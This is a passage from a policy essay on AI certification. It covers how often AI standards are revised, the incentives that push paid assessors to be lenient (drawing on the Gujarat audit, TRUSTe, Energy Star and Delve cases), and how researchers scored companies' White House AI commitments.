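Euro NCAP sets the dates for updating its requirements well in advance. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* lists updates in 2026, 2029 and 2032. Under Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), all tests stay the same during each three-year period. The changes between periods can be large. Euro NCAP (2025) called the 2026 update the biggest since it introduced the overall rating in 2009. Five stars remain the maximum, but earning them gets harder with each update, so every rating shows the year of the requirements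 it is based on.

A Euro NCAP rating is valid for the rest of the period in which it was awarded, plus two more periods. A rating awarded in January 2026 therefore lasts almost nine years, until the end of 2034, while one awarded in December 2028 expires on the same day, after six years. Euro NCAP tells consumers that ratings last six years, which is the minimum. After expiry, newly built cars of that model become "unrated", while those built earlier keep their stars. Letting earlier versions keep their rating has little use for an online AI service, because the provider can replace the model for every customer at once. It could work for models that customers download and run themselves.

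Euro NCAP advises company fleets to choose cars with a five-star rating no more than three years old. AI buyers could similarly write contracts that accept only certificates issued against the current or previous edition of the standard.

Euro NCAP chooses which models to test, partly by how well they sell, so a carmaker cannot escape a harder test by declining to renew. AIUC and ISO certifiers, by contrast, depend on companies applying, and a company that dislikes a new edition of the standard can let its certificate expire.

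AIUC-1 is the only one of the three that moves at anything like the speed of AI. Its release of 15 July 2026 has 51 live requirements, and some of the detail could hardly have appeared in a standard finished in 2023. For example, it tells companies to restrict agents to approved MCP servers. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a way of connecting models to outside tools and data that Anthropic introduced in late 2024.)

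AIUC revises its standard every three months, but parts of it can still be out of date. The July 2026 text suggests that companies base their list of attacks on a 2023 NIST publication, although NIST had issued a newer edition sixteen months earlier, in March 2025. AIUC cites the newer edition as a source in its own FSB response. The outdated reference probably does little harm, because it is only an example within a control.

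### Calculating how far the rules lag

Suppose an operator revises its standard every *T* months and every participant switches at once. At any moment the rules are between zero and *T* months old, and on average they are *T*/2 months old. If some AI capability doubles every *d* months, then by the midpoint between revisions it has grown by a factor of 2^(*T*/2*d*). With a doubling time of four months, the results are:

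| Revision interval | Average age of the rules | Growth by the midpoint | Growth just before the next revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 1 year | 6 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 3 years | 18 months | 23-fold | 512-fold |
| 5 years | 30 months | 180-fold | 33,000-fold |

By the midpoint of a five-year interval, 7.5 doublings have occurred, which is growth by a factor of about 180. Most of the growth comes in the second half, so judging a slow schedule by the standard's average age makes it look better than it is.

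The table also understates the lag in slow schemes because it leaves out the transition. If participants have *R* months to switch to a new version, one that always waits until the last day works under rules that are between *R* and *T* + *R* months old, or *T*/2 + *R* on average. With a five-year interval and a three-year transition, that average is 66 months. Halving the interval would reduce it by 15 months, and cutting the transition to one year would reduce it by 24. An operator that can't draft faster can therefore still reduce the lag considerably by shortening the transition. Drafting adds further delay because a text reflects what its authors knew some time before publication.

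These factors depend heavily on the doubling time. If the capability doubles every year instead of every four months, the five-year midpoint falls from 180-fold to less than sixfold. The four-month figure comes from estimates of the longest tasks AI agents can complete in half of their attempts, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. Researchers disagree about how informative this measure is. The tasks are mostly in software, results depend on which tasks the testers pick, and an agent that succeeds half the time is still unreliable. A 180-fold increase in task length also doesn't make a model 180 times as dangerous.

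Some requirements stay useful as AI agents take on longer tasks. For example, AIUC-1 requires companies to record where they process data, which is as useful for a strong model as for a weak one. A rule that a person must review each action goes out of date much faster, because an agent that works for hours may take thousands of actions. The calculation is best applied to each requirement separately, to find the few that need frequent attention.

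### What can stay fixed?

Researchers can now use the two AI standards to test Cihon and colleagues' advice to emphasise governance criteria and keep technical criteria open to change.

ISO/IEC 42001 consists mostly of stable requirements, such as internal audits and regular management reviews, that do not depend on a particular kind of model. By a rough count, a third of the requirements in AIUC-1 concern how the company runs itself. It must name someone accountable for each kind of system change, vet its model suppliers, plan for security breaches and review its decisions every quarter. The rest concern the agent and its tests. They include filtering inputs, blocking unauthorised tool calls and keeping passwords out of generated code.

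The governance requirements will probably last, but they can miss new dangers. AIUC-1 requires each company to write its own list of risks, and one of the quarterly outside tests covers the additional high-risk outputs on that list. This test will not cover a risk the company has not thought of. The company is also supposed to update the list as threats emerge, so it does some of the revising that the operator would otherwise do. An assessor can confirm that the list exists and has a recent date, but needs technical knowledge to notice what is missing.

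The rule on system changes has a similar gap. Under AIUC-1, companies should require approval for changes such as choosing a different model or removing a safeguard, and for other changes with a material effect, such as a 10% shift in evaluation scores. If a supplier updates a model without changing its name, and the update gives it a dangerous capability that the company's evaluations don't measure, the scores may barely move and the company would not have to approve the update.

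General wording can also be easy to satisfy. AIUC-1 requires companies to "implement or document" guardrails against AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That requirement could go a decade without revision, but in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that documentation alone can be enough to pass in judgement-based categories like this one.

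How fast the thing named in a requirement changes is a better guide to how long the requirement will last than whether it is a governance or a technical criterion. Some technical aims are very stable. Customers will never want an agent to leak passwords, for example. Some governance rules, however, contain numbers or lists that date quickly. CDEI makes the related point that more detailed cybersecurity certifications tend to have shorter useful lives.

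AIUC-1's layout suits this approach. Each requirement is a sentence or two, such as a duty to prevent harmful outputs, followed by controls that a company should or may adopt, and then by examples that name particular tools, benchmarks and attacks. An operator could keep the requirements fixed for three years, as Euro NCAP does with its tests, and revise the examples every quarter. It could reserve full consultation for the requirements, where a change affects every participant, and let a small technical group maintain the controls and examples. Thresholds need care, since changing a single number can weaken a requirement as much as deleting the requirement would.

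### The costs of revising quickly

Frequent revisions make it hard for participants to prepare for a standard. Restricting what an AI agent can access across a large company's systems may take six months, and by then a standard revised quarterly will have changed twice. A participant may reasonably do the minimum and wait for the next version. Euro NCAP's fixed periods avoid this problem because carmakers know which tests a new model will face at launch.

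Certificates also become harder to compare. If AIUC lets each certificate run for its full 12 months under the edition used in the audit, certificates based on five different editions can be valid at the same time, compared with two for ISO 14001 during its transition. Two certificates under the same edition may also differ, because some AIUC-1 requirements are optional, including the one on flagging high-risk outputs for human review. In its response to the FSB, AIUC recommends that an assurance record identify the version of the criteria used. AIUC-1 certificates should display their edition prominently, as Euro NCAP displays the year beside its stars.

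Participants may find it easier to influence a standard that changes often. Every revision is a chance to ask for a softer rule, and few outsiders have time to read a new draft four times a year. ElevenLabs both holds an AIUC-1 certificate and contributes to the standard. This doesn't show that it has obtained any favours, and the drafters need the knowledge of companies that build agents. These companies also send experts to ISO committees, but there they have to persuade people from many countries, whereas AIUC is a single company that wants customers.

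A change that loosens a standard can also look like routine cleanup. One of the two requirements that AIUC retired in early 2026 was "Share transparency reports". AIUC merged it into a requirement to document a transparency policy and keep a store of model cards (short descriptions of a model and its limits), which AIUC now describes as optional. The merger may have removed a real duty or only a duplicate. Buyers who care about transparency reports can check the changelog and ask the vendor whether it still shares them.

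### Europe's late AI standards

The European Union has had the opposite problem. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards by 30 April 2025 to support the AI Act. Companies do not have to use the standards, but one that does can be legally presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, so meeting the deadline would have given companies more than a year to prepare.

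CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. They assigned small groups of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to skip the usual final vote before publication if its public enquiry succeeded. The following month the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were not ready.

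The shortcut kept the public enquiry but removed the members' last chance to reject the finished text. If one stage has to go, that seems the right one to drop, because the enquiry lets people outside the drafting group point out mistakes. But the bodies made the choice late and under pressure. An operator can avoid that by deciding in advance which stages it may skip in an emergency. It can also give any text adopted that way an early expiry date.

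The missed deadline was public because a law depended on it. When a purely voluntary scheme falls behind, certifiers can keep issuing certificates under the old standard, and buyers may not notice.

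## Choosing, paying and checking the assessors

Even an up-to-date standard is of little use if assessors pass companies that do not meet it. Under ISO/IEC 42001 and most other certification schemes, a company chooses and pays its own assessor, so an assessor that fails a client may lose it to a more lenient competitor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

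An assessor can give in to this pressure without lying outright, by taking a smaller sample, accepting a written policy without asking whether anyone follows it, or reading an ambiguous requirement in the client's favour. Credit ratings provide some evidence that payment affects assessments. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

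### When honesty pays

A simple model shows what keeps an assessor honest. Suppose it can pass a client that ought to fail, and gains *g* by doing so, perhaps because the client then renews its contract. With probability *p*, somebody discovers the false pass and the assessor loses all its future profit, which would have been *f* in each period. The assessor gives the next period a weight of *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, compared with the present. Next period's profit is therefore worth *δf* today, the profit of the period after that is worth *δ*²*f*, and so on. The whole series adds up to *δf*/(1 − *δ*). Honesty pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

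*p* · *δf*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *g*

The numbers below are invented for illustration and assume a profit of 10 per period.

| Weight on the next period (*δ*) | Future profit at stake | Expected loss if *p* = 0.1 | Chance of discovery needed to deter a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 100% |

The two assessors face the same chance of discovery and earn the same profit, but the second would pass a failing client for any gain above 1. Even a cautious assessor can have a low *δ* if it expects to leave the market soon or doubts that a new scheme will survive, because it then has little future profit to protect. This is a concern for AI certification because the schemes are so young. It helps if the assessors are established firms with other audit business that a scandal would damage, since that raises *f*.

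Economists have published fuller models of this problem, including Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro's 2012 model of credit-rating agencies. Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that better-paid agents are less corrupt if somebody supervises them. The formula gives the same result. Better pay raises *f* and supervision raises *p*, and because the formula multiplies them, a generous fee does not deter corruption if the chance of discovery is zero.

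The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. It covers only one false pass at a time, but an assessor that gives several can still lose its reputation only once. Suppose each false pass is worth 7 to the patient assessor in the first row. Cheating for one client is unprofitable because the expected loss is 9. Cheating for ten clients gains the assessor 70, while the chance that somebody discovers at least one false pass is about 65%, so the expected loss is only 59. An assessor that would not cheat for one client may therefore still profit from cheating for many.

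Discovery also may not ruin the assessor, contrary to the model's assumption. Buyers may never hear of it, and clients who want an easy pass may even prefer an assessor known to be lenient. Some psychologists argue that people who work closely with a client may lose their impartiality without any deliberate calculation.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. The auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator.

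The rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the results were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the work would have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

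Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of them for the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
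2. A central pool of research money paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the original visit. Auditors knew that this could happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

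The researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at plants under the old arrangement. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% of them over it. The auditors had placed 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, while only 19% of the colleges' readings fell there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

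Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Of the auditors' particle readings, 39% were still in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements, which shows that some auditors still cheated. Fifteen audit firms worked under both arrangements in the second year, and the same firms reported more pollution at plants that could neither choose nor pay them, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

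The plants responded to honest reports by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water and almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The regulator usually closed or disconnected plants at more than ten times the legal limit but rarely those slightly over it, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants cut their pollution while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

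The sample was too small to test the four parts separately, but there are hints that two of them had effects of their own. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, and auditors under the old arrangement became more accurate after the colleges had rechecked one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, rechecks do little if a plant can still rehire a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. They estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and, tentatively, the benefits at $7,300.

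The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with auditors too. Gujarat was still persuaded, and in 2015 it introduced software that assigns auditors at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by a research network the researchers belong to. The plants now pay a fixed fee.

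### Adapting the remedies to a voluntary scheme

Gujarat could order its plants to accept an auditor they had not chosen, but an AI company that dislikes its assigned assessor can leave a voluntary scheme. An operator that copies the experiment may therefore lose participants, which probably explains why so few schemes try it. In a workable version, the operator would keep a list of approved assessors and draw one at random for each participant. The participant could object on stated grounds, such as the assessor also working for a competitor, and the operator would then draw another name.

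Paying assessors from a common pool is easier to arrange. Each participant pays the scheme a fixed fee, and the scheme pays the assessor the same amount whatever the result. The assessor no longer depends on any one client, but the scheme still depends on participants' fees, so its operator may be tempted to tolerate lenient assessors.

Rechecks would raise fees modestly, by 10% if each costs half as much as a full assessment and the operator orders one for every fifth certificate. A company may have replaced its AI model before the second team arrives, a problem that Gujarat did not have, so the scheme should require participants to keep the assessed version available for a few months. Honest teams will also disagree more often than in Gujarat, because no instrument measures an AI system's safety the way a laboratory measures particles in chimney gas. The scheme should therefore probably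 tie pay to accuracy only for tests that two competent teams can repeat with the same result.

Rotation is the most familiar remedy and, on its own, perhaps the weakest. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop false reports. Plants still chose their next auditor, so a reputation for leniency remained valuable. Rotation also means that every new assessor has to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this learning is expensive. For an AI management system, one assessor per three-year certification cycle seems reasonable, provided the company does not pick the next one.

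Publishing the assessors' reports raises *p*, because competitors, journalists and researchers can then look for mistakes without the scheme paying them. Companies will object that a full report reveals security weaknesses, and sometimes they will be right. The operator can still publish the scope, the tests, the number of faults found and the assessor's name. It can also publish how often each assessor fails a client. The first assessors it rechecks should be those that have never failed a client, though they may just have well-prepared clients.

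Accreditation by an outside body does not remove the conflict of interest. Even the separate decision-maker that ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires works for the certifier, which wants to keep the client. Gujarat's auditors also had official approval, which they could lose for cheating. The value of accreditation seems to depend on whether the accrediting body repeats some of the assessors' work and removes firms that do it badly.

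### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show that they handled personal data responsibly. Its customers, which included Microsoft and eBay, paid up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009) asked in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than others.

His test assumes that a seal is evidence of a site's trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Weak checks by the certifier may lead to *adverse selection*, where untrustworthy sites are more likely to have the seal because dubious companies have the most to gain from looking respectable.

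Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software tested downloads for spyware and entered a different email address in each sign-up form to measure how much junk mail followed. Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of those without it. The difference remained when he allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

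A competing seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with only three failures among the 287 sites that held its privacy seal. Its operator required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and examined them in more detail, while TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves. Three failures are too few to establish that the seal was informative, however, and among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimate was that those with the seal were slightly more likely to fail. The detailed checks also limited how many sites BBBOnLine certified. It had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

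TRUSTe seems to have declined gradually. None of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members it had in January 2006 did. Edelman could not observe past behaviour, so he assumed that a site that was bad when tested had always been bad. He suggests that visitors learn slowly. The first members were reputable companies, and later members could benefit from the trust those companies had earned. In the honesty model, slow learning delays the loss of future profit, which makes that loss easier for a certifier to ignore.

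TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures show that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that it turned away the right sites. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years, and that it had not required any member to make changes in response to the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003.

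Edelman's study also calls for caution, because he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and SiteAdvisor's tests did not match TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe did not limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could flood its users with mail and still deserve the seal. Some of what he found is therefore means-ends decoupling, which more honest assessors would not have fixed.

In November 2014 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with TRUSTe that strengthened the case against the company's checking. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every holder of its seal each year, but the agency alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these rechecks between 2006 and January 2013. The agency also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

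TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed recheck. The final order, which FTC (2015) announced the following March, barred the company from misrepresenting its certification process but did not stop it from issuing seals. In the honesty model, a certifier loses everything if caught, but TRUSTe lost far less. Participants and buyers had no easy way to notice the missed rechecks. If a scheme publishes the date of each participant's latest check, anyone can see when a recheck is overdue.

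### Fake products with an Energy Star label

Since 1992 the US government has used the Energy Star label, which NTIA cites as a model for AI certification. In 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested how hard the label was to get. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how they invented four manufacturing companies and submitted 20 products that did not exist.

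Energy Star certified 15 of the fake companies' products. It approved a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator without looking at the company's website or questioning its claims. It also approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes of submission, and a heat pump that was supposedly more efficient than any on its list. Real businesses then contacted two of the fake companies about buying from them because they were Energy Star partners.

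For most products the programme relied on the manufacturer's own figures, and it required independent verification for only four of the 20. In two of those cases the requirement stopped the investigators, because Energy Star chose the firm. In another they got around it by self-certifying that the product met a safety standard. Two cases are little evidence, but they fit the findings from Gujarat, where auditors also became harder to fool or persuade once the client could not choose them.

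Officials replied that they also relied on tests of products already on sale and on manufacturers reporting each other. GAO did not examine those controls, and its fake products could never have gone on sale. The exercise therefore showed how easily a dishonest company could join the scheme, but it did not measure how many real Energy Star products failed to meet the program's requirements.

*Energy Star program is under fire* (Waters, 2010) reported that by April 2010 the agencies running Energy Star had already announced new steps, and that Senator Susan Collins, who had asked for the investigation, was preparing her own proposals. Graham's *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* described the old programme as an honour system that the agencies were now making less vulnerable to fraud. Since 2011 manufacturers have needed approval from an independent certifier, based on tests in a recognised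 laboratory, and the certifiers retest a sample of products each year. Manufacturers still choose and pay the certifier, which creates the usual conflict of interest, but the yearly retests keep it in check.

The operator of an AI scheme could copy the investigators' method by building an agent with known faults, entering it under an invented company name and seeing which assessors pass it. A few such applications each year would give the operator a rough estimate of *p*, which is otherwise very hard to know. The operator should tell assessors in advance that these tests will happen, but not when, because expecting a test gives them a reason to be careful.

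### The allegations against Delve

A more recent case involves security audits of technology companies. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain security and privacy certifications. Its main product is for SOC 2, a widely used American framework under which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls and writes a report. AIUC-1 is modeled on SOC 2, though this case does not concern AI safety.

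In March 2026 an anonymous author, who claims to work for one of Delve's clients, accused Delve of supplying the conclusions that independent auditors were supposed to reach. According to *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed clients' audit reports, which were practically identical from one company to the next. The author alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and findings before anyone had reviewed the evidence, and that two audit firms, which handled more than 99% of Delve's recent clients, signed them. The company's software allegedly also offered clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place.

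The author reports that Delve denied the accusations when clients asked about them and blamed jealous competitors. The account is anonymous and openly hostile, and the author had pooled complaints with other dissatisfied clients, but the author also published the leaked material so that readers could check it.

If the allegations are true, the conflict of interest differs a little from the usual one. An ordinary assessor that fails a client risks losing that client, but an audit firm that gets most of its work through one software company risks losing all of that work, so *g* is far larger. Scheme operators should ask assessors where their clients come from as well as who pays them.

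The clients had little reason to complain. The author admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate, because rewriting them would have taken too long. A company that wants a certificate to win a contract may be happy with an assessor that asks no questions. Its customers bear the loss, though they have no part in the arrangement. They also had little chance of noticing a problem, because a company normally shows its SOC 2 report only to selected customers, and someone who reads a single report cannot tell that hundreds of others have the same wording. An operator that collected every report could find copied passages with ordinary software in an afternoon.

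### Who checks the checkers at AIUC-1?

AIUC carries out most of the steps behind an AIUC-1 certificate, from writing the standard to selling the insurance. The vendor chooses its auditor from the firms AIUC has accredited, and the auditor collects evidence and writes the report.

Lenny Zeltser discusses the resulting conflicts in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The auditors compete for repeat business, and he points out that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged confidence in SOC 2. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor also decides what counts as one and which of its agents to submit. An outside body accredits ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers such as Schellman, but only AIUC authorizes Schellman to audit for AIUC-1. No independent body has to confirm that AIUC picks competent auditors or would drop a careless one.

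Putting AIUC in charge of the tests prevents the vendor from shopping around for an easy tester, much as the investigators could not choose their own verifier at Energy Star. It is less clear how far this applies to the quarterly tests, because Zeltser says AIUC runs them, whereas CompliancePoint says the vendor must appoint third parties. A vendor that appoints its own tester can look for a lenient one, so buyers have reason to ask who chose the firm that ran the latest test.

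AIUC still needs customers, and when one fails a test, AIUC may lose the sale of both a certificate and an insurance policy. Zeltser cites the security specialist Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates conflicts at every step. Zeltser adds a comparison with credit-rating agencies, whose dependence on the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

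AIUC's founders reply, as Zeltser reports it, that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict. If AIUC certifies an unsafe agent and the agent causes damage, AIUC has to bear the loss. This is a serious argument, because it does not depend on anyone discovering that the certificate was undeserved. Let *q* be the chance that a wrongly certified agent leads to a claim, and *L* the part of that claim that AIUC pays. Honesty then pays if:

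*p* · *δf*/(1 − *δ*) + *qL* ≥ *g*

The impatient assessor in the earlier table had an expected loss of only 1. If, to use invented numbers again, a false pass has a 2% chance of causing a claim of 500 and AIUC pays all of it, the expected loss rises to 11. If AIUC pays a tenth of the claim and other insurers pay the rest, it rises only to 2. The founders' argument is therefore stronger when AIUC keeps more of the risk.

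Even if AIUC keeps all of the insurance risk, its incentive covers only some of the harm an agent can do. An insurer pays only for losses that the policy covers and somebody can prove. If a customer-service agent gives thousands of people slightly bad financial advice, few of them may trace their losses to it. AIUC could also respond to a doubtful agent by charging a higher premium instead of withholding the certificate. That might be sound insurance, but the certificate does not show buyers the premium. The auditors, whose evidence AIUC relies on, bear none of the insurance losses.

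AIUC could fix part of this without giving up its business model. It already approves the auditors, so it could assign them to vendors instead of letting vendors choose, and have a second firm repeat a sample of their work. Handing accreditation to an outside body would be harder because AIUC would lose some control, but it would address the most obvious gap between AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001. Until then, buyers should ask whether AIUC insures the agent they are considering and for how much. If the agent is certified but AIUC doesn't insure it, the founders' argument does not apply to it.

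## Tracking whether companies still keep what they signed

The pledges that AI companies signed at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 have no assessor, but researchers, journalists and campaign groups have checked them, mostly from documents the companies chose to publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of the White House pledge. It scored 16 companies and found public evidence that the average company had done about half of what it promised.

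### How to check a pledge from outside

1. Save the text as the companies signed it, with the date, the signatories and any statement of which products it covers. Save every later version separately. Web pages change without much notice. For example, the page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained extra signatories in February 2025. Wang and colleagues also found that companies often take down old documents or bury them deep in their websites.

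2. Split the text into *indicators*, questions narrow enough to answer yes or no. They should stay close to the pledge's own wording, because a company never agreed to the checker's improvements.

3. Write down what evidence counts as a yes before scoring anyone. Wang and colleagues refined their criteria as they scored and disagreed, which is understandable in a first attempt. The risk is that scorers who adjust a criterion halfway through can already see which companies will benefit.

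4. Choose a closing date, collect evidence up to that date, and record when each document appeared.

5. Have two people score every company separately, then publish how often they agreed.

6. Send each company its draft scores and print its reply. A reply may point to a document the scorers missed, but an assurance without evidence shouldn't earn a point.

7. Repeat the exercise on a fixed schedule with the same indicators, and report any new ones separately. Otherwise a company's score can change because the questions did.

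### One promise from text to score

The fourth White House commitment concerns outsiders who find faults in AI systems. Part of it is a promise "to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay people for reporting security flaws. Wang and colleagues turned this promise into a single indicator of whether a company's existing programme covers its AI systems.

Adobe had extended its bug bounty to Firefly, its image generator, so it received a 1. Salesforce also claimed credit for its bug bounty, but it received a 0 because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Adobe received a 0 on the commitment's second indicator, for setting up bounties, contests or prizes, because it had only extended an existing programme. Adobe scored 50% on the commitment overall, and Salesforce scored 0%.

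Salesforce might earn the point by adding a sentence to its website, so its 0 doesn't show that it turns away reports about its AI. A 1 can also overstate what a company does. Google, Microsoft and Meta all received the point for their bounties. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a news report from a year after the first companies signed, quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who runs the tracker AI Lab Watch. He pointed out that the three companies' bounties excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. But he said the promise was so vague that even a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies".

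### The White House commitments at the end of 2024

Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, making 480 scores across the 16 companies. They used only information the companies themselves had released by 31 December 2024, and judged each company on its main model at that date.

OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the closing date. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

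| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | 2 | 34% |
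| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them has the model. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, and it ranks last on either figure. The two figures differ because Palantir has all three points in the detailed scores but is listed in the text among eleven companies with none.

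Companies did best where a promise suited their commercial interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company received the point for helping citizens understand AI.

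The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the pledge suited the first group's business better. Its commitments were nearly the same for every company, including those that mostly don't develop models and so have few model weights to protect. Some low scores are therefore probably due as much to a badly targeted pledge as to carelessness.

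These figures depend on how the researchers counted. Eight companies developed no audio or image models but received all four points for marking such content. Anthropic's 80% includes four of these points. Leaving out all 32 lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%. Giving each commitment equal weight, whether it has two indicators or seven, lowers the average to 49%.

The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the scores, and two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The researchers settled the disagreements by discussion, but OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic still means very little. No reasonable change in method would remove the 21-point gap between OpenAI and Apple.

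An earlier check relied on companies' own accounts. For MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), journalists asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. The magazine rated their progress on testing as "good". Wang and colleagues, who wanted documents showing what the tests covered, gave the same six companies an average of 67% on red-teaming. Rishi Bommasani, who took part in both projects, told the magazine it was unclear whether the companies would have done these things without the pledge. Neither check can show whether they would have, because nobody recorded what the companies were doing beforehand.

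Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on the White House, which created no means of monitoring the pledge or telling the public about progress. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. They suggest that companies publish a report on what they did for each commitment six months after signing. On that schedule, the six companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 would report by the end of March 2027. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments alongside its actions. The researchers recommend this format to other companies but don't endorse everything Anthropic claims there.

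### What others have measured since

The White House scores describe the companies as they were almost two years ago. Anthropic's scores, for example, rest largely on documents about Claude 3.5, a model the company has replaced several times. More recent work focuses on companies' own frameworks and their safety practices in general rather than the White House pledge.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. The scores were low, which the researchers consider natural in a young field. Vague wording is a bigger problem for anyone tracking companies' promises, because it often left no way to determine whether they had been kept.

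Trackers can lapse too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025 and a second site, AISafetyClaims.org, two weeks before that. Both sites depended on one person. By contrast, SaferAI, the non-profit behind the 12-framework study, updated its ratings in July 2026. A tracker's date, like a certificate's, is worth checking before citing it.

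### The AI Safety Index

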